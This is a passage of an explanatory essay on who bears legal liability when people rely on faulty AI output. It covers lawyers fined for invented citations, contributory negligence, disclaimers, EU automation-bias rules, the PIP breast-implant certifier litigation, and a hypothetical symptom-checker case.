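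These penalties partly punish dishonesty, so they don't show how seriously courts take over-reliance alone. The lawyer in *Fletcher* blamed public legal databases for the invented quotations, but the judges searched those databases and didn't find the quotations. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a lawyer who answered questions about four invented cases by sending the court 1,395 pages of other case law. Ohio's Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely in November, though she had also neglected several clients. By contrast, a Delaware judge fined two lawyers $3,000 over false citations but spared a third, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

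Courts are strict partly because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes. Elrod wrote that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the risk. Her court had considered making lawyers certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that existing duties of accuracy were enough.

Checking matters most when the AI supplies exactly the case a lawyer hoped for. According to Dinsmore, the court that fined the two lawyers noted that AI is more likely to invent a case when little or no real authority supports the user's argument. A lawyer with such a weak argument may also be more eager to believe the invented case.

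### When the victim was careless

A lawyer's over-reliance mostly harms other people. When users harm themselves by relying on bad advice, a court may reduce their compensation because they were partly at fault. English law calls this contributory negligence. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, published a non-binding statement on liability for AI. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel concluded that contributory negligence can reduce a company's liability but never remove it. If a court finds a user 25% responsible, a $100,000 award becomes $75,000.

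Under the EU's new product liability directive, a court may reduce the award, even to nothing, if the user was partly at fault. Courts in most American states reduce it in proportion to the user's fault, though many award nothing to users who were mostly to blame. In a few states, users who were at fault at all get nothing.

Under the directive, only the fault of the injured person, or of someone they are responsible for, counts against their claim. If a doctor carelessly accepts a wrong result from defective software, the patient can still claim full compensation from the software's maker despite the doctor's fault. The maker may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards, depending on national law.

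A court would judge whether a user was careless by what a reasonable person would have done. The experiments on over-reliance could help users argue that they weren't careless. In one, most people gave up a correct answer when an adviser that had always been right before argued against it. A mistake that most people would make is hard to call careless, though common behaviour can still be unreasonable, as speeding is. The British panel thought the defence that the user was careless was most likely to succeed against people who use AI commercially.

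In the *Moffatt* case, Air Canada similarly argued that the customer could have read the correct policy, because its chatbot's wrong answer had included a link to it. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another.

### What a disclaimer achieves

A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't excuse a defect under the EU's product rules. English law also prevents businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. A disclaimer helps a company more when the user loses only money, because it may show that the company never accepted responsibility for the answer. The law firm A&O Shearman lists disclaimers, good records and human oversight among the practical safeguards that could matter in AI disputes.

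Overlooking a general disclaimer is weak evidence that a user was careless. If the disclaimer appears under all 100 of an assistant's answers and five are wrong, it doesn't help the user find the five. A user can act on a specific warning, such as "This app cannot assess chest pain. Call an ambulance". The British panel mentions failing to follow a system's instructions and warnings as possible contributory negligence, which describes a user who ignores a specific instruction much better than one who overlooks a general disclaimer.

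Companies also have reason to doubt that disclaimers protect users. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, even a blunt warning about flattery had no clear effect on how much a chatbot swayed people. A company that knows of such results and still relies on a small-print disclaimer can hardly claim to have dealt with over-reliance.

### Should makers have to prevent over-reliance?

The main argument for holding makers responsible is that they can predict over-reliance and reduce it. A maker can test how often people accept wrong answers, then change the design for every user at once. An individual user usually notices too few errors to learn when to be suspicious.

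The EU's AI Act reflects part of this argument by requiring providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. The requirement is among the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed.

Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to add a notice to the manual. They argue that because the Act requires effective human oversight, it should also require measures that reduce the bias. But providers control only some of the causes, such as the design of the screen and the instructions. The deployer decides how much training reviewers get and how many cases each of them handles, and a notice would do little for a radiologist who has 12 seconds per scan.

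The EU AI Act mentions automation bias only in the providers' duties. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this duty plausibly includes making overseers aware of the bias, but a court might disagree.

The duty will also be hard to enforce. One wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, because the overseer might have made the same mistake without AI. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look at records such as the time of each approval. If a hiring manager approved 200 rejections in ten minutes, that would be good evidence that nobody had read the applications.

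A provider might also protect itself by making overseers too suspicious of the system's answers. The overseers would then reject some correct answers, which would harm the deployer and the people affected by its decisions.

The opposing argument is that professionals are paid to check their work. Part of a lawyer's job is to make sure the cases they cite exist, and lawyers might take less care if a software company had to pay for their mistakes. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the British panel concluded that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, and also for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have.

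This argument is convincing for legal citations, because they are quick to check and the answer is clear. It is much weaker when checking takes as long as doing the work, or when the employer allows no time for it. The person who signs off on the result then takes the blame for a problem that the maker or employer could have prevented, a position Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

Blame also depends on what the maker promised. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which specialist legal research tools gave hallucinated results 17% to 33% of the time, though newer versions may be better. If a company advertises such a tool as free of invented cases, a lawyer who believes this and files an invented citation still has to answer to the court, but might reasonably sue the company for the cost of the penalty.

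An injured person shouldn't have to wait while a maker and a professional argue over how to split the liability. In the British panel's example, an NHS Trust (a public body that runs hospitals) buys a defective diagnostic tool. The Trust couldn't avoid liability to a patient by blaming the developer, but it could ask the developer to contribute, according to Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2*.

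### Why a certificate doesn't excuse a defect

A provider that follows an official European standard gets a "presumption of conformity", but this doesn't protect the provider from an injured person's claim. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), complying with legal requirements is a defence only if the compliance itself caused the defect.

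Suppose a law required medical apps to delete each patient's history after 30 days, and an app gave dangerous advice because it had deleted the record of an allergy. The app's maker might have a defence. The maker wouldn't have one if the app had passed every required test but gave the advice because of a fault the tests missed.

Breaking a safety rule counts against a maker, but courts don't presume that a product is safe even if its maker obeyed every rule. This seems right, since nobody can anticipate every fault when writing a standard. A certificate can still help a company sued for carelessness, because an outside examination is some evidence of care.

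### The breast-implant certificates

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with industrial silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*. PIP needed a certificate to sell the implants and hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland (a different company from TÜV AUSTRIA and TÜV Saar) to audit its quality system. After PIP became insolvent, many women sued the certifier, although they had never dealt with it.

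In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, the certifier TÜV Rheinland says in its defence that PIP deceived it by systematically hiding its use of other materials, and that the rules required a certifier to check the manufacturer's procedures, not to test the implants. A court convicted PIP and its managers of defrauding TÜV Rheinland.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000 from the certifier. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. A German appeal court rejected the claim. It held that certification wasn't meant to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough as long as nothing looked suspicious, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability*.

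The EU's highest court disagreed about the purpose of certification, ruling in *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2017) that the certifier's involvement was meant to protect the people who would use the devices. The certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test implants or read business records, but it had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left national law to decide when a careless certifier must pay damages. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year because nobody had shown that the certifier had such evidence.

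French courts disagreed about whether the certifier was liable. In 2013 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay about $3,300 to each of some 1,700 women, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2015. France's highest court set aside the appeal ruling in 2018. The certifier's side had stated that it checked PIP's records of raw materials, and the judges held that it should therefore have investigated further. It might then have noticed that PIP had bought far too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold (Jones Day's *French Supreme Court*, 2019).

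In 2021 a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent but dismissed many of the claims. According to TÜV Rheinland, these included the claims of all women who had received their implants before September 2006. The cut-off suggests that a certifier can be liable from the time it should have noticed a fraud, even if its earlier work was acceptable.

### What this means for AI seals

The implant rulings suggest that an AI certifier could be liable to a user who never paid it, particularly if it ignored a warning sign. For software, warning signs might include a series of similar complaints, or an error rate in hospitals far higher than in the certifier's tests.

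The rulings apply less directly to voluntary seals. The EU court based its view of certification on a medical device law, and no such law governs a seal like Know Center's, so an injured user would have to show under ordinary national law that the certifier owed users a duty of care. That might be easier if the certifier promoted the seal to the public as a reason to trust the product. When a company assesses its own system for the CE mark, an injured user has no outside certifier to sue.

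The French reasoning could also encourage other certifiers to check less or describe their checks vaguely, because TÜV Rheinland got into trouble partly because its side claimed to have checked the raw-material records. Lawmakers can prevent this by prescribing the checks. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation, for example, requires certifiers to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

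### How much should a certifier pay?

Suppose a certifier could add a $30,000 test that lowers its chance of passing a dangerous app from 10% to 4%, and that a dangerous app does $2 million of harm. The test would prevent an average of $120,000 of harm, so it is worth doing. How the certifier responds depends on what it has to pay for:

| The certifier pays for | Does it run the test? | Added cost per certificate |
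|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Probably not | $0 |
| Harm from dangerous apps it passed carelessly | Yes | $30,000 |
| Harm from every dangerous app it passed | Yes | $110,000 |

The $110,000 covers the cost of the test plus $80,000 for the 4% chance of having to pay $2 million. If certifiers owe nothing for their mistakes, they can sell cheap seals without checking closely, and TRUSTe's web seals showed that the risk to their reputation may not stop them. Making certifiers pay for every mistake would force them to charge so much that small developers might go without a certificate. A certifier that owed $3,300 to each of the 400,000 women with PIP implants would have to pay $1.32 billion, and few would risk that for an auditing fee.

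Liability for carelessness therefore looks like the best rule, and it is roughly what Edelman proposed for web seals. In practice it would cost more than $30,000, because even careful certifiers would have to pay lawyers and courts would sometimes make mistakes. A cap on payments could make the risk easier to insure, but it has to be high enough to make careful testing worthwhile. In this example, if a certifier had to pay for every dangerous app, the cap would have to be at least $500,000 per app for the test to pay for itself. The AI Act already requires the outside assessment bodies it relies on to carry liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability.

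### A symptom checker that advised waiting

Imagine that a woman in the EU has chest tightness, nausea and pain in her jaw late one evening in 2028. She enters these symptoms into an app that her health insurer offers. The app suggests indigestion and advises her to see a doctor if she still feels ill in the morning. She waits, but she is having a heart attack, and the delay causes $100,000 of harm. The maker sells the app under its own name, and an outside body has certified it.

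| | Answers for | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | A defective app, even if it took care | Pays, because the app missed well-known signs of a heart attack |
| Deployer (the insurer) | Its own carelessness | Pays if, for example, it ignored complaints about similar mistakes |
| Certifier | Careless testing, or ignoring warning signs | Pays if its carelessness let the fault through and national law allows the claim |
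| User | Her own carelessness | Loses nothing, because she used the app as intended |

The woman's best claim is against the maker, since she wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Under the directive, courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, and a symptom checker is arguably such a product. She could claim the full $100,000 from the maker and leave the maker to recover a share from anyone else at fault.

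The certifier isn't among the businesses that the directive makes liable, so she would have to show that it was careless. Suppose it tested the app on 2,000 cases, but only five were women having heart attacks. An app that misses one in five such women would still get all five right about a third of the time. An expert witness could argue that a careful certifier would have tested far more such cases. Her claim against the certifier would matter most if the maker went bankrupt, as PIP did.

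Now suppose that the maker updated the app after certification to reduce unnecessary emergency visits, and that the certified version would have told her to call an ambulance. The maker would still have to pay, because it controls the updates. The certifier probably wouldn't, because no mistake in its original testing caused this harm. But it might be liable if its scheme required it to review the update and it approved the change carelessly, or if it knew that the maker was displaying the old certificate with an untested version and did nothing. If the insurer had made the change without the maker's consent, it could count as the manufacturer of the modified app and have to pay instead of the maker.

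The result could also change if the woman had ignored a clear warning. Suppose the original app had filled the screen with "Chest pain can be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now", and she had dismissed it to get to the advice. A court might put her share of the blame at 40% and award her $60,000, or decide that the app wasn't defective at all. But she could argue that an app that detects an emergency shouldn't then suggest indigestion, and that makers should expect frightened people to look for reassurance. If the only warning had been "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen, the court would have little reason to reduce her compensation.
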